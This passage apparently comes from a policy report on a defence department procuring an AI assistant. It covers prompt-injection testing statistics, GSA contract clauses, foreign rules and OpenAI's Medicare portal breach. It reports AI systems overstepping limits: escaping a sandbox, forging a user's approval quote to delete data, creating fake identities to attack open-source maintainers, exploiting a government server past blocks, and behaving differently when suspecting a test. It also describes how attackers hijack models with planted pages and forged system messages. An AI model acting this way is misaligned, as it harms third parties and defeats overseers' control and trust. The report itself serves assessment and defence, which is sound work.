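Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the easiest of the four models to hijack when tested against the stronger one. Both versions of Shade had trained on the test scenarios, which most real attackers could not do, and Anthropic considers the resulting rates higher than a customer should expect. That is probably right for ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service that wanted the basing files might build a copy of the assistant and practise on it.

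Fable 5.1's result also shows why testers need to know which system they are testing. Its safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although the filters had already removed the most suspicious ones. Filters meant to prevent misuse had therefore sent most requests to a model that was easier to hijack. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of the previous version could not easily tell which model was answering them.

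### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose an assessor tries 300 planted pages on the basing assistant and none of them gets the price out. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor can find the highest plausible rate by setting this probability to 5%:

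(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 300 attempts at an attack fail, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is no higher than about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, only about one test in twenty would produce 300 failures in a row. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has the following chance of succeeding at least once:

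1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

An assessor would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures, to be confident that an attacker with 100 tries had no more than a 1% chance of succeeding. Automated attackers make tests of that size possible, but 30,000 slight variations on one page would not count as 30,000 independent tests.

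In Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on withstood all ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the highest plausible success rate for attackers would be about 0.3%. But attempts at the same scenario are similar, so they are not fully independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, the test cannot rule out that attackers would succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

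Dependence between attempts also affects predictions about repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts with a constant 4.7% chance of success would have reached about 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower, probably because some scenarios were easy to break while others resisted almost every attack. For a fixed set of attacks, assuming independence can therefore overstate how much an attacker gains by repeating them.

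### Attackers who learn

The calculation from 300 failures assumes that future attacks will resemble the test attacks, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the calculation implies.

The swarm of AI agents that Kurakin and colleagues built seems to have improved in this way. It beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. If its chance of success per attempt had stayed the same, it should have beaten the model in about 26 scenarios at most. The difference is modest for a test of this size, but it is consistent with what one would expect from agents that share notes on their failures.

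Attackers can also practise on a substitute before attacking the real system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A foreign service could practise on a commercial version of the basing team's model in the same way.

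In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks by members of the public. The formula would put the highest plausible success rate for such attacks at 0.05%. Willison accepted that developers' training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. If a host government learned the department's top price, the damage would be irreversible because the department could not take the information back.

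### When a result no longer applies

A model update is a reason to repeat a test, but even a test shortly before release may involve a different version from the one released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

A changed setting can have a similar effect without anyone noticing. Gray Swan had labelled some of its tests of Claude models "without thinking", meaning that the models did not reason step by step before answering. But Anthropic had changed a default in its programming interface, so the models were in fact reasoning. The mislabelled results appeared in earlier reports before Gray Swan found the error. The basing team should record every setting during a test and check that the system in use has the same settings.

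A new tool gives attackers new ways to reach a model. On the fixed set of attacks, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts when it used ordinary software tools, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. If the basing team tested its assistant on document searches and later let it control a browser, the earlier test would provide little evidence about how well the assistant resists attacks in the browser.

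Changing the system prompt can also invalidate a test result. In the 2025 challenge, the agents' rules were in their system prompts, and one common attack was a forged system message that added an exception to one rule. If the department rewrites the basing assistant's prompt, even just to get shorter answers, it may make such a forgery either more or less convincing, and the only way to find out is to run the attacks again.

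A model that recognises a test is the hardest case, because it may behave more carefully than it would at work even though the system has not changed. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can make a scenario more realistic by using genuine office documents, with the secrets replaced, instead of emails from an obviously invented company, but they still cannot be sure that the model does not suspect a test.

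After each change, the department could rerun a standard set of attacks automatically. This would show whether the new version had become worse at resisting them. It would not find new weaknesses, so the department would also need people or a trained attacker to look for those from time to time.

### Behaviour that testing missed

During 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. One involved an Australian government website. The incidents are evidence that testing had missed some of what the agents would do with real tools and real work. They also show a gap in prompt injection tests, because an agent can exceed its instructions without reading any hostile text.

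OpenAI paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It also strengthened its protections against unauthorised actions before releasing GPT-6 Astra. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that in simulations run by outside evaluators, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack people who maintain open-source software. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the findings come from OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI's 0% result was accurate for the situations it had tested, but it did not show how Astra would behave in others.

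Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap. Outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, caught several recent incidents involving its models. In one, a partner ran Fable 5.1 thousands of times in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. In a single run, the model exploited a flaw to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test without anyone noticing.

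Anthropic found other rare behaviour by monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, a test of 300 responses would have about a 3% chance of including such a case. At the same rate, the 57 million prompts that GenAI.mil had received by May 2026 would produce about 5,700 cases. Staff there use different models for different work, so this figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast. But the comparison suggests that monitoring a system in use can reveal behaviour that no practical test would find.

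### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary scheme for the government to examine some AI models before their release. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model 30 days before releasing it to any other organisation. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the final order forbids using its terms to make government clearance compulsory.

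The National Security Agency, CISA and NIST are among the agencies responsible for the scheme. They had to create a classified set of tests to decide which models it covers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the scheme was meant only for models with a big advance in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, not for minor updates. A new version of a model on GenAI.mil could therefore replace the old one without review under the order.

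The review also measures whether a model could help someone break into a computer system, whereas the basing team needs to know whether someone could use a web page to take control of the model. In an Anthropic test, for example, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. That is strong evidence that it could help an attacker, but the test did not measure whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in a page about Site B.

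A more capable model may not be much harder to hijack. Across the 13 models Dziemian and colleagues studied, those with higher scores on difficult science questions had somewhat lower attack success rates, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Cyber ability affects how much harm a hijacked agent could do. If the basing assistant can run code, a model that is good at finding software flaws would be more dangerous under an outsider's control.

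Developers generally welcomed the order because it is voluntary. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for a security company, objected to the secrecy. He argued that classified tests and limited early access would keep useful models from the people defending networks. Some secrecy may be justified, but a civilian agency choosing an assistant may learn nothing from a test if its staff are not allowed to read the results.

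In September the leaders of six technology companies signed a separate accord with the White House. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, reports that they promised internal monitoring and an independent outside auditor to check that their safeguards work. The monitoring concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on stopping models from accessing systems in unintended ways. An auditor could use the accord to investigate unauthorised actions like those OpenAI disclosed. The department would still have to run its own test, or require the vendor to pay for one, to learn how often a planted page would succeed against the basing assistant.

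## What must a vendor promise in the contract?

A department can attack a vendor's service in a test only if the vendor has agreed, and that agreement normally belongs in the contract. An authorization to operate cannot replace the contract, because it records only a government official's decision to accept a system's remaining risk. If the vendor later trained a new model on the basing team's prompts, the official could withdraw the authorization and stop the team from using the assistant, but the vendor would still have the new model. A contract binds the company itself, including the parts that no assessor visits. Some contract duties also outlast the system, such as the duty to delete the basing files, which begins when the department stops using the assistant.

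### What the GSA clause covers

The General Services Administration (GSA) issued unusually detailed terms on 28 September 2026 in clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that the agency can make before formal rulemaking. Such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). GSA has promised a public comment period before it adds the clause to the regulation.

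The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, so older contracts may lack it. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, may add it to an existing contract but must give the company something in return.

The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' analyses. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The June draft had exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, which might have excluded an office assistant like the one EchoLeak attacked. The final clause still exempts products in which the model is "incidental or ancillary",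 so a vendor could argue that the assistant is a minor part of its office software.

The clause normally does not apply to a contractor's internal use of AI. Suppose the basing team hires consultants to compare the three sites, and the consultants use their own chatbot to summarise the engineering surveys. The government would be buying a report, not the chatbot, so any protection for the surveys would have to come from other terms in the consultants' contract.

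Other agencies can buy through GSA's contracts, so the basing team would get the clause if it ordered its assistant that way. The team would not get the clause automatically if the Defense Department bought directly from the vendor. In July, Senator Warren was still asking the department for the full terms of its AI agreements.

### Who owns the data, and who may use it

Under the clause, the government owns what its staff put into the model and what the model produces for them. It also owns custom work done for it, while the vendor keeps the underlying model. The vendor may not train or improve models with government data unless the contract expressly allows it. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the vendor may not sell the data to third parties or use it to inform advertising.

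The data must generally stay on agreed premises or in services that FedRAMP has approved. MeriTalk reports that vendors must also keep the data logically separate from other customers' data, using software to enforce the separation even if customers share machines. Companies that provide hosting, maintenance or technical support may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, a phrase that leaves a lot to the vendor's judgement. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was more specific, requiring vendors to log and justify each time a person looked at the data and to let the government see the log. Such a log might have exposed an arrangement like Microsoft's "digital escorts" much earlier.

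The final clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The inference can come from several items together. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at GSA's July listening session. The definition would cover a list of questions that gave away the basing team's shortlist.

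However, Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the model's "data outputs". A similar exclusion in the March draft covered only technical data without government usage context. If the final exclusion has the same limit, the vendor must protect a log that reveals the shortlist. The basing team should ask for written confirmation of that interpretation before it uploads anything.

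The contracting officer can weaken several of these protections by agreeing to another data location, authorising training or letting the vendor keep data after the contract ends. The team therefore needs to read its own contract as well as the published clause.

### Notice of incidents and model changes

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |
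| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing about it |
| Planned material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider decides to retire it | Within five business days of the provider's notice |
| Change that materially worsens safety, bias, truthfulness or performance | Within seven days |

Most of these deadlines come from The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the seven-day rule comes from FedScoop. After an incident, the contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. A report made under FedRAMP's rules can satisfy this reporting requirement if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

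The 72-hour rule may not cover a weakness that nobody has exploited. A vendor could reasonably argue that a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers reported privately before any known attack, is not yet an "incident". The basing team might then keep using a vulnerable assistant for months without the vendor breaching the clause. A department that wants to know about serious unexploited flaws should ask for a separate requirement that the vendor disclose them, although these early warnings would need protection from leaks.

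The seven-day rule lets a vendor report a harmful change after making it. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the harmful change. If the final clause works the same way, a vendor could make a change on 1 March, notice the harm on 20 March and report it on 27 March, after analysts had used the worse model for almost four weeks. The vendor also decides whether the harm is "material", so it might never report a small rise in the success rate of planted pages.

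The 30-day notice is more useful because the team can prepare for the new model. The March draft would also have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The basing team could use that time to test both models with the same questions and attacks. Under the final clause, when an outside provider retires a model, the contractor must use its best efforts to give the government access to the successor.

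If an assistant searches for documents, reasons in steps or uses tools, it must also give users a summary of the steps it records. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, and the summary may be short if the system records few steps. The March draft required more, including the sources retrieved and any decision to pass a request from one model to another. A record of those decisions would have mattered with Claude Fable 5.1, whose filters sent many test requests to an older model that was easier to hijack.

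### Suppliers and foreign governments

One company may sell an assistant, another may host it, and a third may have built the model. The clause therefore requires the main contractor to pass duties on to its subcontractors, which is known as flow-down. These duties now apply to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the system. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its best efforts to check those subcontractors.

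The contractor will often check its subcontractors by collecting documents. The Legal 500 notes that subcontractors' signed statements and existing certificates can serve as evidence. A reseller could therefore pass the model developer's assurances to the government without being able to test them.

The contractor must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. Some changes, such as those made to comply with a privacy law, may be harmless, but others could introduce censorship. The basing team would particularly want to know about any change requested by one of the three host governments.

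GSA softened its rules on foreign suppliers. The March draft banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The final clause instead requires contractors to "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the United States and protected against foreign government control. Contractors do not have to pass down the foreign-control terms for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only published weights are not exempt.

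The distinction is sensible in principle, because published training data give investigators more to examine, but it may be awkward to apply. A contractor that downloads published weights often has no contract with their developer, and the developer never receives the government's data, so it is unclear how the contractor could pass a duty on to the developer.

### Which promises can the buyer check?

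| Duty | What the basing team can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| No training on government data | Whether distinctive text later appears in the vendor's public models | Nearly everything else, because most training leaves no visible trace |
| Data location and separation | The hosting service's assessment records, and whether one test account can read another's files | Copies made by support staff or kept in backups |
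| Incident reports | Its own logs, for signs of an attack it was not told about | Incidents visible only inside the vendor's network |
| Notice of model changes | Differences in the answers to a fixed set of questions and attacks | The reason for a difference, and changes the tests miss |
| Foreign modifications | Some effects, such as different answers in different languages | Who asked for the change |
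| Flow-down | The subcontracts and signed statements, if the contractor shares them | Whether the subcontractors keep their promises |
| Export of data | Whether a trial export opens correctly in another system | The vendor's cooperation when the contract ends |
| Deletion | The vendor's record of what it deleted | Whether another copy remains |
| Suspension | Everything, because the government can stop its own staff using the model | Nothing important |

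The training ban is the hardest of these promises to enforce. The team could include an invented name for a hangar at Site B in several prompts and later ask the vendor's public model about that hangar. If the model produced the name, that would be good evidence of a breach, but the team would learn very little if it did not, because models memorise only part of their training text. An audit of the vendor's training records would be more informative, but the vendor would have to allow it.

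The vendor must also promise to delete fine-tuned weights, embeddings, caches and backups as well as the files themselves. Embeddings belong on this list because they are sensitive too. But a search of the vendor's systems could not prove that nobody had made another copy, and a court order or a law on keeping records could delay deletion. The basing team can rely less on this promise by never sending the vendor its most sensitive notes.

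The government relies least on the vendor when it can observe the model's behaviour itself. The clause lets it run automated assessments for truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". If the team tested the assistant every night, it could detect many changes before the vendor reported them. The right to test is probably worth more than the seven-day notice, provided someone pays for the tests and reads the results.

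### From the March draft to the final clause

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Ban on all foreign components | Preference for US companies' models | Preference for US systems, with exceptions for open ones |
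| Suppliers | Contractor responsible for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to achieve both | Detailed mandatory duties | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
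| Vendor's share of shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft would also have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", a phrase similar to one at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would have barred vendors from relying on their own discretionary policies to refuse a request. GSA narrowed the licence in June, and Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the agency dropped the ban on such refusals.

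Contractors objected to how far the duties reached down the supply chain. According to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the June draft would have applied to model developers and other suppliers that might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase the clause in. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this principle when it limited the flow-down requirement to subcontractors that handle government data.

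The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) argued that burdensome terms would drive companies away and leave the government "less, not more, secure". Its members sell to the government and would benefit from lighter terms, but the argument has some force. A small company with a safer product may be unable to afford the lawyers and record-keeping, and the government would then depend on fewer suppliers. The argument is much weaker against the notice duties, because a company that cannot tell its customer that it has replaced the model is a poor choice for sensitive analysis.

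The argument for stricter terms is that the basing team can read the assistant's answers but cannot inspect the vendor's support desk or training runs. Unless the contract requires the vendor to keep records of these, the team may have no evidence after a leak. The March draft's access log and model-routing record were therefore better for the buyer than the final clause's reported terms. The draft's ban on foreign components was harder to justify, because a modern AI system can contain hundreds of open-source components from many countries, and an honest contractor might have been unable to certify compliance.

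The final version relieved some of the earlier critics, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that they still worried about how it would work in practice. Vendors still object that the clause overrides their commercial terms wherever the two conflict, because they prefer to sell to every customer on the same terms. For the government, this override is one of the clause's main benefits, since an ordinary service agreement may let the vendor change the product whenever it likes.

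### The budget office's two memoranda

GSA's drafts drew on memorandum M-25-22, the government-wide policy on buying AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB asks agencies to favour American products, protect the government's rights in its data and avoid vendor lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that would be slow or costly to end. To prevent lock-in, GSA's clause requires the vendor to export government data in standard formats that other software can read, and forbids restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service.

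For the basing team, a useful export would include document permissions and past conversations as well as the 40,000 files. It still wouldn't reproduce the assistant, because another model might respond differently to the same system prompt. The team should try an export early in the contract, while the vendor still wants the team's business.

Bradley (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that M-25-22 directs all agencies to adopt similar requirements, so vendors should expect comparable terms outside GSA. But the memorandum excludes national security systems. If the Defense Department classes the basing study as one, the memorandum's protections do not apply automatically, even though the files may be more sensitive than anything on a civilian network. The contractor security rules planned under section 1513 of the 2026 defence act could eventually provide some of the missing protections.

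The second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the content of model outputs and implements a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order set two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires language models to be truthful, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral and nonpartisan, and bars developers from deliberately building in ideological judgments that users have not asked for or cannot readily see. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma".

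Under M-26-04, agencies must obtain enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. This can include the vendor's usage policy and a model card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model. These documents help a buyer ask better questions, but the vendor writes them, and even an honest vendor cannot cover every subject the analysts will ask about.

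### Truthfulness and neutrality in contracts

An agency can check a model's truthfulness more easily than its neutrality. The basing team could write 200 questions whose answers appear in its own surveys and leases, and count the assistant's mistakes. It could also remove some of the documents and see whether the assistant reports that the answer is missing. These tests would be useful whatever the vendor promised.

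Neutrality has no comparable answer key. If the assistant warns that a base at Site C would provoke local protests, one official may see useful analysis and another may see political bias. The objection to a neutrality term in the contract is that the official who controls the money may end up deciding which of them is right. A vendor anxious to keep the contract might train its model to avoid conclusions that officials dislike, making the assistant less useful as a check on a favoured plan.

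Supporters of contract terms that require political neutrality can argue that vendors already shape their models' answers and that the public never voted for the vendors' choices. This is a good reason to require disclosure of the developer's instructions to the model about political subjects. A buyer can read those instructions as evidence, whereas a promise of neutrality is very hard to prove or disprove.

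GSA removed most of the neutrality language from its final clause. A vendor now has to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, so its model could fail a government test without the vendor breaking the contract. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use if it dislikes the result. An agency may also have to add its own neutrality terms, because the executive order remains in force.

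The Defense Department issued contract templates on truthfulness and neutrality in October 2026, and its contracting officers will face the same problem of proof. The executive order directed OMB to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. An exception makes sense for a model that plays a hostile government in a war game, because it has to argue for that government's ideology. There is much less reason to exempt the basing assistant from a duty of accuracy. A secret study has fewer readers who might notice a false figure, so a strict accuracy term would be more valuable there than in an ordinary office.

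### The ban on DeepSeek and the Senate bill

Section 1532 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, from its systems. Contractors may not use it in their work for the department either, although the law allows waivers for purposes such as research. Unlike GSA's preference for American systems, this is a ban that vendors cannot negotiate away.

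The department can easily enforce the ban against a product sold under DeepSeek's name, but enforcement is harder when a contractor has adapted the published weights and renamed the result. The department can ask which model the contractor started from and, if the contractor hands over its weights, compare them with DeepSeek's. If the contractor provides only an online service, the department mostly has to rely on the contractor's answer. The ban also doesn't address poorly defended models from other companies.

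The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would put reporting duties for large AI contractors into law. These duties would improve on the GSA clause because they would apply whichever office signed the contract, and its contracting officer could not waive them. The reports would still be the vendor's own account of its conduct, so their value would depend on whether the department could inspect the records behind them. A size threshold would spare small companies the paperwork, but it could miss a small supplier whose software connects a large vendor's model to the basing files.

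## What do other governments and alliances require?

Other governments buy many of the same American models as the Pentagon, but they differ over who approves a system, what evidence that person needs, and whether AI gets its own security rules. Unlike the Pentagon, US allies also have the problem that their supplier is subject to another country's law.

### Britain's move away from accreditation

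Until 2023 the British rules resembled the American ones. The Ministry of Defence's *Rule 10*, since withdrawn, required every computer system to have a security approval, called accreditation, before it could store or process official information. In May 2023 the ministry announced that accreditation was ending. Teams had often "bolted on" security at the end of a project, according to the ministry's *Secure by Design* (2023). The ministry wanted the people running each project to take responsibility for security from the start.

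Under the replacement, also called Secure by Design, a Senior Responsible Owner answers for a system's security from the first plans until disposal. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) requires this official to state how much cyber risk the project may carry. The team must keep a register with a named owner for each risk, review it at least every quarter, and correct any security failures before the system handles ministry data. Teams choose their own set of controls. The ministry suggests NIST's SP 800-53 as one option, so a British basing team could start from the same catalogue as an American one.

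Independent specialists still assess some Ministry of Defence projects, but they point out risks and leave the decision to the owner, according to Logiq's *DART Accreditation and What MOD Assurance Looks Like in 2026*. Logiq sells the ministry's suppliers a service that was accredited under the old system, so it has a commercial interest in explaining why buyers no longer need that accreditation. Its account of the assessors' role is consistent with the ministry's description of them as a source of "independent specialist opinions".

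The owner knows the project, controls its money, and can pay for a security test without asking another office. But the owner also wants to finish on time. If the vendor replaced the basing assistant's model a week before the minister's meeting, the owner, who had promised the minister an answer, would have to decide whether to delay for new tests. An American authorizing official might be slow and know less about airfields, but would usually have less to lose from a delay.

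The ministry checks suppliers separately. Its staff rate each contract's cyber risk from Level 0 to Level 3, and the supplier answers a questionnaire about the controls for that level. Since March 2026 the ministry has also accepted an independent certificate as evidence that a supplier meets those controls. Logiq notes that the certificate covers the company and not its products. A vendor could therefore hold the right certificate and still sell a model that follows instructions on a web page.

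The change also left teams unsure what to do. In February 2025 the Ministry of Defence admitted in *Secure by Design user-centred guidance now on Digital MOD.UK* (2025) that the policy "didn't completely answer the users' questions", and the ministry rewrote its guidance. UK Government Security's *Secure by Design Policy* makes a similar approach compulsory across central government.

### Britain's rules for AI

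The UK Ministry of Defence has a separate directive for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which applies to office software as well as weapons. Each use of AI gets a rating for ethical risk, which determines who must approve it. The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister, decides on critical risks. Decisions on moderate or minor risks stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project.

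Teams rate the risk that remains after their safeguards, assuming that the safeguards work. This saves senior officials from reviewing every harmless tool, but if a team overrates a safeguard, the decision can go to someone too junior. A basing team might call its risk minor because a filter screens out planted pages, even though attackers who adapt can get past most filters.

JSP 936 also requires a security analysis that covers the supply chain, the data and where developers built the model. The team must tell the risk owner about every remaining known vulnerability. A Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy. An officer assessing a closed American model would have to rely heavily on what the vendor chose to disclose.

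UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed such an officer. Complying with the directive is harder. In 2024 the ministry called it an "aiming point" because many of the tools that teams needed to comply were unfinished.

The British government's AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, is more specific about attacks on models and covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Its 13 principles apply to a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should record where their training data came from and publish hashes of their models so that buyers can check them. They should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The US Defense Department's Tailoring Guide instead leaves the authorizing official to judge how much evidence a new version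 needs.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary, but a buyer can make the standard binding by naming it in a contract, which is easier than negotiating 13 principles with each vendor.

### Australia's independent assessors

Australia puts more weight on outside inspection. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, endorses private assessors through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An assessor compares a service with ASD's Information Security Manual and reports which controls work. An authorising officer in each agency reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk, as the assessor does not pass or fail the service.

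IRAP shares some of FedRAMP's limits. Vendors who want government customers usually hire the assessor themselves, although an assessor who wrote a dishonest report could lose ASD's endorsement. ASD's manual calls for a new assessment of a cloud service at least every 24 months. A model could change between assessments, so an authorising officer would also need to know which version the assessor had examined.

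Australia has separate rules for the use of AI. Each civilian agency must name officials accountable for AI and publish a statement about how it uses the technology. Staff may put routine official information into public chatbots, but nothing more sensitive. In February 2025 the government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems. The policy on AI use excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, so an Australian basing team would have to follow the Defence Department's own rules.

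Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for federal agencies, now includes advice on the most advanced AI models. It warns that they make old systems and known flaws more dangerous, creating a "vulnerability storm". The Australian Signals Directorate advises replacing or isolating outdated systems, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. An incident in June 2026 involved an outdated system.

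### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

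The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. No published account mentions a hostile instruction. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met blocks and "found a way around" them.

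| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability is real |
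| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The government therefore waited 83 days for notice, including at least 29 after OpenAI knew. OpenAI attributed the delay after it knew to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian officials share some of the blame, because their own systems had not detected the intrusion and they took nine days to pass a warning from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

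The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, but said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said in September that the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That is harder to accept given the later timeline, which shows the agent trying to get the Institute's non-public data.

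No purchasing contract could have closed the reporting gap that the breach exposed. A duty like GSA's 72-hour notice protects an AI service's customers, but Services Australia was a bystander to OpenAI's test. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they could choose whether to report such breaches. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

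On 24 September the Australian government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covers reporting duties, criminal penalties and how agencies share warnings. On 10 November Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

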